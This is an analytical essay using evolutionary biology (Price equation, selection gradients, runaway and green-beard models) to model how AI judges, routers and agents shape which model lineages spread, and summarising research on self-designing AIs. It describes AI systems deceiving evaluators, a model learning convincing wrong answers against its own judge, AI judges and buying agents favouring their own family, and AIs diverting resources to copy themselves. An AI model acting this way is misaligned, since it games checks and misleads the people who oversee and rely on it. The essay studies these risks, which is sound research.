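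## When the choosers' dispositions start to decide: a calculation

If people approve most of what AI selectors propose without reading it, the selectors' preferences will influence which models spread. The size and direction of that influence depend on how strong those preferences are, what people prefer in the choices they still make, and what developers change when they train the next model. An equation from evolutionary biology separates these influences.

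### The Price equation

George Price had worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory. Price (1970) introduced his equation for the frequency of genes, but it gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, such as the share of a model's answers that flatter the user, and w is fitness, the factor by which a lineage's share grows. Cov is covariance, which is positive when lineages with more of the trait grow faster. E is the average over lineages, weighted by their current shares, and Δz is the change in the trait from a model to its successor. A trait's average rises if lineages with more of it gain share (selection), or if successors have more of it than their parents (transmission).

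Suppose three lineages make up a market.

| Lineage | Share now | Share next period | Fitness | Answers that flatter, now | Answers that flatter, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 20% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 40% | 30% |

If every successor flattered as often as its parent, the average would rise from 19% to 22%, because C took share from A. The selection term is therefore +3 points. But the developers of B and C trained some of the flattery away, which lowers the average by 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.5 points, to 17.5%. Because C grew, its correction lowers the average more than it would have at C's old share. As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out, a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the transmission term.

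Price noted that the equation also works outside genetics. For example, if students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter the course and those who complete it. Researchers have since applied the equation to open collaboration systems, where people modify one another's work, as in *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*.

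The equation is an identity, so it cannot predict what will happen without further assumptions about what determines fitness. Critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is useful information for a child learning the game, and that the equation likewise defines selection and separates it from everything else.

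In Harris's model, people control fitness and AI systems control transmission. When AI selectors influence which systems get bought, run or scored well, they affect fitness too. If a leaderboard uses an AI judge's scores to rank rival models, the scores affect selection between lineages. If a developer uses the same judge's scores to filter training data, any bias stays inside one lineage and counts as transmission.

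### Holding capability fixed

C may have grown because it flattered its users, or because it did the best work and happened to flatter them too. The covariance is the same either way. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists a way to separate the two, a regression of fitness on several traits at once. For a disposition d and capability c, it is

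w = α + β_d d + β_c c + error

The selection gradient β_d is the change in fitness per unit increase in the disposition, with capability held fixed. A disposition is a direct determinant of selection if β_d is not zero.

Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, combined this regression with Price's equation. The selection term then splits into the disposition's own effect and the effect of its correlation with capability:

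Cov(w, d) = β_d Var(d) + β_c Cov(c, d)

In the invented cases below, one standard deviation of capability raises fitness by 0.20. The last column gives the change due to selection, in standard deviations per period.

| Case | Gradient on the disposition | Correlation with capability | Change in its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hitchhiking | 0 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Direct determinant | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
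| Unpopular, but common in capable models | −0.04 | 0.5 | +0.06 |

In the last case, the disposition spreads even though selectors dislike it. Hitchhiking stops once somebody builds an equally capable model without the disposition, but a direct determinant keeps spreading because selectors are responding to the disposition itself. A neutral disposition can become more or less common by chance, but nothing pushes it steadily in one direction.

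Lande and Arnold tried their method on bugs that Arnold had collected after a storm on the shore of Lake Michigan. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, gives the gradients as −0.74 for wing length and 0.58 for the thorax, so if two bugs had the same wings but one had a thorax one standard deviation larger, its relative fitness was 0.58 higher. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings, which lowered their fitness, so comparing thoraxes alone would have hidden the advantage of a large one. These effects were unusually strong. The average across thousands of published estimates is 0.16, and it may be as low as 0.05 after correction for sampling error.

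A regression can hold fixed only the traits that somebody measured. If flattering models also answered faster and nobody recorded speed, the regression would attribute any effect of speed to flattery. Svensson therefore endorses an old warning that biologists should treat a gradient as a hypothesis until they have tested it by experiment. Malte Andersson did this with African widowbirds by cutting and gluing the males' tails, and found that longer tails brought them more mates. AI researchers can run such experiments more easily. Chen and colleagues came close when they rewrote two answers in the same style and had the judges choose again.

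Holding capability fixed also hides any effect that works through capability. If a habit of delegating makes a model's reviews more thorough, and the regression includes thoroughness, the habit will have a near-zero gradient even though it caused the model's success. That is acceptable here, because buyers who choose thorough reviews are getting what they wanted.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reasons similarly about training in its behavioral selection model. In that model, patterns inside an AI system gain influence when the behaviour they produce helps to get them selected. For example, if a judge gives extra marks for flattery, a tendency to flatter gains influence.

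### When AI selectors share a taste

The selection pressure on a disposition depends on who is choosing. The calculation below is only an illustration and uses invented strengths, because nobody has measured the real ones for any disposition.

Let D be the delegated share, the fraction of selection decisions that AI selectors settle. Suppose that AI selectors of every lineage have a taste for some disposition, and that being chosen by them raises the fitness of models with it by b. People dislike it, and their choices lower fitness by k. The gradient is then

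β_d = D × b − (1 − D) × k

The disposition's average rises, transmission aside, when D × b exceeds (1 − D) × k. Solving for D gives the threshold

D = k ÷ (k + b)

- If k = 0.02 and b = 0.005, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.025 = 80%.
- If k = 0.005 and b = 0.02, it is 0.005 ÷ 0.025 = 20%.
- If k = 0, so that people are indifferent, any delegation at all is enough.

Buyers are probably indifferent to many of a model's traits. Few have a view on how often it hedges, or on which of two similar phrasings it uses. On matters like these, nothing opposes even a very slight preference among AI selectors.

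In the PNAS study of product descriptions, AI selectors chose GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, and human raters chose them 36% of the time. Measured from an even split, b is 39 points and k is 14 points, so GPT-4's text would win most contests once AI selectors made more than 14 ÷ (39 + 14) = 26% of the choices. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, which AI selectors chose 66% of the time and human raters 29%, the threshold is 57%. This is a rough calculation based on a handful of human raters, and it concerns product descriptions, so it is weak evidence about dispositions that buyers meet in daily use.

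Crossing the threshold determines the direction of change but not its speed. With D at 90% and the first pair of strengths, the gradient is 0.0025, and the ratio of models with the disposition to models without it would take about 280 periods to double. With the second pair, the gradient is 0.0175 and doubling would take about 40 periods. If a period is a model generation of six months, doubling would take about 140 years with the first pair and 20 years with the second.

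Developers could also cancel a trend this slow with little effort. When half of all models have the disposition, its variance is 0.25, so a gradient of 0.0175 raises the average by about 0.4 points per generation. Removing the disposition from one in every hundred successors that would have had it lowers the average by about 0.5 points. Developers would have to notice the trend first, though. Transmission can also increase a disposition. The biased filter in the insurance example raised flattering examples from 20% to 23% of the training data in one pass. If the trained model's behaviour followed its data, that rise would be several times larger than the rise from market selection.

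Calculating D also requires weighting decisions by their consequences. If people make only 1% of the decisions but those decisions allocate half the resources, D is 50%.

### When selectors favour their own family

A different calculation applies if selectors disagree because each prefers models from its own family. Suppose developer X has a market share of p and developer Y has the rest. AI selectors (routers, judges and purchasing agents) make a share D of decisions, and they run on X's and Y's models in proportion to market share. Each selector gives its own family an advantage of a. Y's models are better, so with impartial selectors Y's fitness would exceed X's by s.

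X's selectors contribute p × a in X's favour, and Y's contribute (1 − p) × a against it, so

X's net advantage = D × a × (2p − 1) − s

X gains share only if this is positive, which means

p > 1/2 + s ÷ (2 × D × a)

If D × a is 0.10 and s is 0.05, X needs more than 75% of the market to grow. With 80% it grows at the expense of a better rival, and with 70% it shrinks. Either change reinforces itself, because selector positions follow market share. If s is larger than D × a, the formula gives more than 100%, so X shrinks whatever its market share.

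The table keeps a at 0.20 and s at 0.05 and changes only the delegated share.

| Delegated share | D × a | Market share above which the worse incumbent grows |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 100% (never) |
| 40% | 0.08 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 75% |
| 75% | 0.15 | 67% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 63% |

Delegation therefore has little effect on a better rival's chances at first, then a large one. Below 25% delegation, the better rival wins whatever the incumbent's size. As delegation rises from 25% to 50%, a dominant incumbent goes from no protection to a good deal of it, even though the selectors are no more biased.

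The result depends heavily on inertia. The calculation assumes that a lineage with 75% of the market would get 75% of new choices if nobody had a preference, which is reasonable for contracts that renew automatically and for code that already calls one company's model. If selectors compared both developers from scratch each time, their opposing preferences would even out the market. If X has 75% and every selector picks its own family 60% of the time, X gets 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55% of the next round. Own-family preference can protect a worse incumbent only where something else already keeps customers in place.

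A new developer is in a weaker position than Y because it has almost no selectors in service to offset the preference of X's selectors for X. If the remaining selectors are neutral, X's net advantage over the newcomer is about D × a × p − s. With D × a at 0.10 and s at 0.05, X outgrows a better newcomer once it has more than half the market.

A developer's share of selector positions can also differ from its market share. OpenAI's models could remain the usual judges in tests of medical AI whichever models hospitals buy. Since X's advantage comes from its share of selector positions, a developer with 80% of them would gain on a better rival in the example even if it had only 20% of the market. A mixed panel of judges would reduce this advantage even if customers kept buying the same models.

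### Mate choice and green beards

Birds face a version of the same problem, because a female's preference for a certain kind of male can pass to her offspring together with the father's looks. Ronald Fisher proposed that such a preference could run away with itself, and Lande built the first formal model of the process. As *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* summarises it, populations in Lande's model have a line of possible resting points:

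male trait = θ + (m ÷ n) × female preference

Here θ is the trait value that is best for survival, m is the strength of mate choice and n is the strength of natural selection against extremes. Whether a population settles on that line or moves away from it depends on how closely the genes for trait and preference go together. Let G be the genetic variance of the trait and B its genetic covariance with the preference. Runaway occurs if

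(B ÷ G) × m > n

If m is twice n, B ÷ G has to exceed one half, so whenever selection lengthens tails by one unit, it must also raise the preference for long tails by more than half a unit. When that happens, each generation of females prefers longer tails than the one before, and the males' tails keep growing.

In the shared-taste calculation, b was constant, so the taste of AI selectors did not strengthen as the disposition spread. It would strengthen if the models with the disposition were also the ones that favoured it when they served as selectors. Suppose a share p of models has both, and selector positions follow market share. The gradient becomes D × b × p − (1 − D) × k, and the disposition grows only if

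p > (1 − D) × k ÷ (D × b)

With D at 50%, b at 0.02 and k at 0.005, this threshold is 25%. A disposition that starts in 10% of models dies out, and one that starts in 40% spreads faster and faster. A large developer could therefore establish a disposition that a small developer could not.

The evidence for a link between having a style and favouring it is mixed. Żatuchin found little or no premium for a model's own prose, while Ansari and colleagues found a large one. The link may not be necessary, since *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* argues that flexible mate choice and the social environment can start Fisher's process without such a link. An AI purchasing agent that reads popularity ratings before it chooses would be flexible in a similar way, since each purchase would make the next one more likely.

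A closer parallel to own-family preference is the green-beard gene, which gives its carriers a visible label, lets them recognise the label in others, and makes them help those who have it. *Selfish genetic elements* traces the idea to a thought experiment by Bill Hamilton, which Richard Dawkins developed and named. If training gives a model characteristic phrasing and also leads it to rate that phrasing highly when it acts as judge, the same process has supplied the label, the recognition and the help. The finding by Awuni and colleagues that familiar wording accounts for much of the same-family effect is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

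Biologists expect green beards to be rare because cheats can exploit them. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that a mutant with the label but not the helping behaviour gets help without giving any, so it outcompetes the rest unless the same gene, or a few closely linked ones, controls both the label and the behaviour. Green beards do exist in yeast, slime moulds and fire ants. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* describes one gene that makes yeast cells stick together in protective clumps. Cells without the gene still lower the fitness of cells that have it when the two grow together.

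The AI case differs in two ways that have opposite effects. A yeast cell loses something by helping, whereas a judge loses nothing by giving a relative an extra half point, so selection against the habit is weaker. But the label is much easier to copy, because a rival developer can imitate a popular judge's phrasing while its own judges favour somebody else. If the imitation is thorough enough, the rival's model may also acquire the judge's preference for that phrasing, and it would then favour the judge in return, as a relative does.

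### Whether a few laboratories outweigh all this

A sceptic could accept both calculations and still think them irrelevant. A handful of companies train the leading models, and any of them can double a lineage's use by cutting prices or end it by withdrawing a model. A bias of one or two per cent looks trivial next to such decisions.

For small biases, the arithmetic supports the sceptic. Suppose there are ten lineages of equal size, five with a disposition and five without, and that business decisions unrelated to the disposition make each lineage's fitness vary from period to period with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the two groups' average fitness will then vary by about 0.3 by chance. A steady gradient of 0.0175 would need over 300 periods to exceed the accumulated effect of chance, while a gradient of 0.10 would need about ten. With so few lineages, only strong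 and persistent preferences would noticeably affect which ones survive.

The argument is weaker where the companies' decisions depend on AI selectors. A manager who withdraws a model because it scored poorly with an AI judge has made a large decision that carries the judge's bias. Such a decision belongs at least partly in D, even if only a few people made it.

If five developers filter their training data with the same model, and that model slightly favours flattery, flattery rises in all five lineages at once. No developer gains market share because of it, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and the whole increase appears in the transmission term. The trend doesn't depend on which company wins, so luck in the market doesn't hide it. The small number of developers makes the problem easier to fix, since five decisions to change the filter would be enough once somebody has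 found the bias.

### The five kinds of selector

The thresholds depend on how much people delegate, how strong the selectors' preferences are, and whether being chosen leads to successors. The table shows what researchers know about each. An empty cell means there seems to be no published measurement.

| Selector | How far people delegate the choice | Measured preference | How strongly being chosen leads to successors |
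|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | Nearly every request, within a list that people approve | In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, a leaning towards models with long reasoning and high limits | Weakly, through revenue and usage records |
| Orchestrators | The number of subagents, and sometimes their models, within limits in the software | | Weakly, unless the developer trains on the records |
| Purchasing and recommending agents | Advice leaves the decision to a person, but code can commit a buyer who never looks | Parikh: Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of answers, others in 15%. Catal and colleagues: up to 39 points towards the agent's own provider | Moderately, through revenue that can last as long as the code does |
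| AI judges | Each score, under a guide that people write | Awuni and colleagues: 3 to 8 points for related models. Ansari and colleagues: 1.2 places out of eight for the judge's own answers | Strongly where scores select training data or set rewards, weakly on leaderboards |
| Research agents | At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026 | | Strongly, through data, rewards and experiments |

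The agents with the strongest preferences in the table recommend or buy products, and they affect successor models only through the revenue they bring in. Judges have smaller measured preferences but can pass them on directly through training rewards. A one-point bias in those rewards could affect the next generation more than a forty-point bias in purchases, if the developer spends the extra revenue on an unrelated line of models.

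The evidence gap is more serious for research agents than for orchestrators, because research agents work most directly on the next model. Researchers could begin to fill it by giving agents built on different models the same training project and comparing the dispositions of the resulting models.

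## What happens over many generations of self-designed systems

When AI systems design their own successors, each generation's choices limit what the next can become. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, April 2026) models this process over indefinitely many generations, with people still rationing the computing power. This simplifies the arrangement at Anthropic, where Claude leads part of the research and people decide what to release.

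### A tree with no way back

Harris treats each AI system as a program and writes the whole process in one line:

y(t + 1) = Q F y(t)

Here y(t) lists how much computing power each program has in generation t. F contains each program's fitness, the factor by which people multiply its computing power when they pass it to its descendants. Q contains the design choices. Its entry for programs m and n is the share of n's descendants that are m.

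Suppose program A has 100 units of computing power and a fitness of 1.2, so its descendants get 120 units. If 70% of those units go to program B and 30% to program C, B gets 84 and C gets 36. If B's fitness is 1.1 and C's is 1.5, the generation after that gets 92.4 + 54 = 146.4 units. The total has grown by a factor of 1.22, which is the average of the two fitnesses weighted by B's and C's shares. Harris proves that total computing power is always multiplied by the average fitness each generation. A program therefore gains share only if its own fitness is above the average.

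In Harris's model, the possible programs form a tree. Each program has one parent, and no path leads back to an earlier program. Harris chose this structure because people and AI systems design software with a purpose, whereas DNA mutates at random and a mutation can reverse. In the standard biological models, reversible mutation lets a population settle into a stable mix of types. A population on the tree never settles this way, because every generation sits one level further out and even an exact copy counts as a new program. Harris therefore studies which branches keep a share of the population.

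### Why growth in the long run beats fitness now

For each program, Harris adds up the computing power that all its descendants hold after s generations, starting from one unit. He calls this total Z(s) and defines the lineage exponent as

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run. In the example below, lineage X grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation, while lineage Y grows by a factor of 1.5 once and 1.1 every generation after that.

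| Generation | Size of X | Size of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 9.2 |

X overtakes Y in the fourth generation and is four times as large by the twentieth, because X's lineage exponent is 1.2 and Y's is 1.1. Y's good start multiplied its size only once, and a steady difference in growth rate eventually outweighs any one-off gain. Y is still larger after one generation, so someone who compared the two lineages then would have chosen the wrong one.

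Exponents can only stay level or fall along a line of descent, because a parent's lineage includes all of its child's descendants. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two children, one fitter than its parent and one less fit, and the change in fitness halves each generation. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its children have 1.5 and 0.5. Descendants of the fitter child can approach 2, but those of the other can never reach 1. In the long run, only the branch that follows the fitter child in every generation keeps a share of the population.

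If a lineage's growth exponent is below that of the whole population, its share of the population shrinks to zero. A lineage can also die out even if its exponent matches the highest one. For example, if one branch has a fitness of exactly 1 in every generation and another has ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, both have an exponent of 1, but the second branch's size falls as 1/t, where t is the number of generations.

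*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that rewrite their own programs, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and examines how well an agent's own test results predict the best score any of its descendants will reach. On 60 software tasks, the score-based measures in two earlier systems had correlations of 0.285 and 0.444 with that best score, weighted by the number of tests. A measure that pools the results of an agent's whole line of descendants had a correlation of 0.778. Without the weighting, the gap was much smaller, with 0.512 for the pooled measure against 0.406 and 0.444.

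Wang and colleagues then used the pooled measure to decide which agents should have offspring. Their best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best solved 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The saving in processor time was clearer, at 517 hours against 1,231. Their measure concerns the best agent a line produces and Harris's concerns how large the line grows, but by either measure a system's present score is a poor guide to its line's future.

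### When average fitness rises

Harris shows that average fitness is not guaranteed to increase over generations of self-designed systems. Biologists might expect an increase because Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection describes conditions under which one occurs, but selection can only choose among the programs that the previous generation proposed. If programs with a fitness of 2 design only successors with a fitness of 1, and these design only successors with a fitness of 0.5, average fitness halves each generation, however carefully people ration the computing power.

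A modest safeguard is to require that every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a descendant as fit as itself, which Harris calls η-preservation. Long-run average growth is then at least η × f*, where f* is the highest fitness that any program on the tree can reach or approach. With η at 10% and f* at 2, this lower bound is only 0.2, and average fitness can keep rising and falling above it or even briefly drop below it.

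Average fitness does converge to f* if fitness is bounded and a stronger condition holds, which Harris calls η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies of itself.

The proof compares growth rates. If η is 10% and f* is 2, unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their descendants to locked lines, so the unlocked part of the population can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. The tree contains a program with a fitness of 1.95, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 every generation. They outgrow the unlocked programs and any locked line with lower fitness. The same argument works for 1.99 or 1.999, so in the end almost all computing power goes to programs with a fitness close to 2.

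Locked copies design nothing new, so as they take over, self-design shrinks to a vanishing share of the population. This takeover can be slow. In the example, a locked line with 1% of the computing power would need about 115 generations to reach 99% if everything else grew at 1.8.

Developers don't currently meet the locking condition, since they often retire a model once its successor is out. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, because it keeps earlier agents and can branch from them, so one bad change cannot destroy a good agent. But an archived agent's offspring are modified versions of it, and it has no protected line of identical copies.

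If fitness has no upper limit, locking guarantees much less. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time, but each new fittest system can leave many useless offspring. In Harris's example, a fraction of nearly 1 − η of the population has zero fitness even as the average grows without limit. He does not know whether the average could also keep falling back to low levels.

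### Fitness, usefulness and deception

A lineage has high fitness when people give it a lot of computing power, whether or not it is good for them. Harris proves that if the average benefit to people at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly, the expected benefit converges to its value at f*. The condition fails if a single bad program can do unlimited damage. If 99.99% of a million programs are close to the best reachable fitness, a hundred are not.

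His most important result for safety concerns systems that gain by deceiving their evaluators. Harris splits fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

He assumes that capability and deception vary independently, so a deceptive system is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If capability can add at most 1.4 to fitness and deception at most 0.1, the highest reachable fitness is 1.5, and a program can approach it only if both are close to their maximums. Under locking, average fitness converges to 1.5, so average capability and average deception must both converge to their maximums.

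The size of the reward for deception affects only how long this takes. With a new model generation every six months, a small reward, like any slight preference, could take decades to have a visible effect. But systems that rewrite themselves automatically could go through the same number of generations much sooner.

The assumption that capability and deception are independent is questionable. If deceiving people took effort that a system could otherwise spend on its work, no system could have the maximum of both. Selection would then favour the combination with the highest total, which might include no deception. If more capable systems are also better at deceiving people, which seems at least as likely, deception would spread faster than if the two were independent.

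### Replacing human judgment

As a remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as scores on task benchmarks. He concedes that systems could still exploit flaws in a benchmark, but they would gain nothing specifically from deceiving people.

The remedy works if the assessment is a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its tests. But the mathematics behind it also applies to traits other than deception. Any trait that adds to fitness independently of capability ends up at its maximum, including when the reward comes from an AI judge. If a judge gives extra marks for familiar phrasing, as Awuni and colleagues' results suggest some do, the assessment is automated but not objective, and selection will maximise familiar phrasing along with capability.

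Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains against such a judge. A model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou checked every final answer against the correct one, but neither the judge nor the training used this check.

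| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

The model had learned to make mistakes that looked right. Rewarding whatever the judge accepted was enough to produce this, without any intention to mislead. When Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded correct answers, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by about three points. This supports Harris's remedy where answers can be checked exactly.

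Adding judges from other families did not solve the problem. Judges from the Llama and Gemma series also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained, although it had never trained against them. A panel of judges from three families that accepted an answer only if all agreed still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Mixed panels can cancel the favouritism of individual judges, but here the judges all tended to accept plausible errors.

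Zhou found that the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that either matches or doesn't, so it would help less when the judge scores helpfulness or style.

The experiment exaggerates the danger for capable models. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to make more convincing. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which was about 79% here, and the gap reached 74 points. When the models could reason normally, the gap was roughly 9 to 13 points, and it did not appear on a test of factual questions. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that the models mostly get wrong, where people are also least able to check the judge.

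### When the population sets its own fitness

A judge that never changes still leaves Harris's theorems intact, because each program's fitness stays fixed, although selection then maximises whatever the judge rewards. The theorems stop applying as stated when the judges, routers and buying agents belong to the population they select. Fitness then depends on who is doing the choosing:

y(t + 1) = Q F(x(t)) y(t)

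where x(t) is the current share of each program. Total computing power still grows by the average fitness in each generation, but the convergence proof needs every locked copy to keep its fitness for ever. A copy keeps its weights, but it cannot keep the selectors that favoured it.

Own-family preference gives a simple counterexample. In the earlier calculation with two developers, the one with 80% of the market outgrew a better rival because most AI selectors ran on its models. If both lineages consisted entirely of locked copies, the worse one would still take over, and average fitness would settle below the level the better one would have reached alone. Harris's theorem would rule out that result if fitness were fixed, but here fitness depends on the selectors, so the population need not end up at the best reachable value, and the outcome depends on the starting shares.

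The economic model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) explicitly includes AI systems' control over resources. Each machine runs an AI that puts the first h units of output into building hardware and the rest into goods for people. The AI also determines which AI the new machines run. Szentes concludes that an AI is optimally aligned only if the AI it puts on new machines is optimally aligned too.

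Suppose each machine produces 10 units of output, and one AI puts 4 of them into new hardware while another puts in 5. If new machines all cost the same and run the AI that built them, the second AI builds a quarter more machines in each generation for every machine it already has. Starting from equal numbers, it has over nine times as many after ten generations, although it leaves people 5 units per machine where the first leaves them 6. The second AI spreads because it builds more copies of itself, even if no one prefers it.

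People can regain some control by fixing the evaluator for a limited time. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which coding agents and the AI reviewers that grade them evolve together. The search runs in stages, and a single frozen reviewer grades all the work in each stage. Meanwhile, new reviewers compete on examples with known verdicts, which the agents' own opinions cannot affect. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on those examples, and the system then erases the scores that depended on the old reviewer.

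If a reviewer can be replaced only by one with an equal or higher measured score, and every measured score is within 2 points of the true score, the new reviewer can be at most 4 points worse than the one it replaces. Small losses could still add up over many replacements.

Iacob and colleagues also found that their reviewers were too lenient towards AI-written papers. They collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with papers by people and by machines. On the software benchmark DeepSWE, agents from the full system solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for agents from a search with a fixed evaluator.

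This system still relies on human judgment, because the known verdicts for mathematical proofs are grades that people gave. A reviewer that learns to match those grades can also learn what impresses human graders, so Harris's worry about deceiving people applies here too, in a weaker form.

### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model extremely simplified and lists what it omits. In the model, AI systems do not communicate, form coalitions or act strategically towards other lineages. AI systems and people do not respond to each other's behaviour. A program cannot change how it designs descendants based on which programs are currently common. The tree also rules out merging two codebases or reusing part of an earlier system.

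Engineers already build systems in which one lineage can draw on others. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, in which agents from different branches improve themselves as a group, so features can cross between branches. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a coding agent that compares how agents from several lineages tackled the same task and uses the comparison to decide what to change in itself.

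Once branches can merge, a program can have two parents and belong to two lineages, and the lineages' shares no longer add up to 100%. A lineage that is dying out can survive as part of a stronger one, and its dispositions can survive with it. This makes it harder to remove an unwanted trait by cutting off the branch where it began.

Later work also relaxes the other assumption, that the evaluator is fixed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates the component that proposes changes from the evaluator that guides the choice among them, and lets both vary over time. It also separates choosing a change from making it permanent, and does not assume that accepted changes improve capability or safety. This approach can describe a system whose evaluator changes, but it does not predict the long-run outcome.

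Biologists use evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price began to develop in 1973, to study traits whose success depends on how common they and their rivals are. Harris suggests using it to study cooperation and competition between AI lineages. Nobody seems to have combined it yet with a one-way tree of programs that design their own successors.
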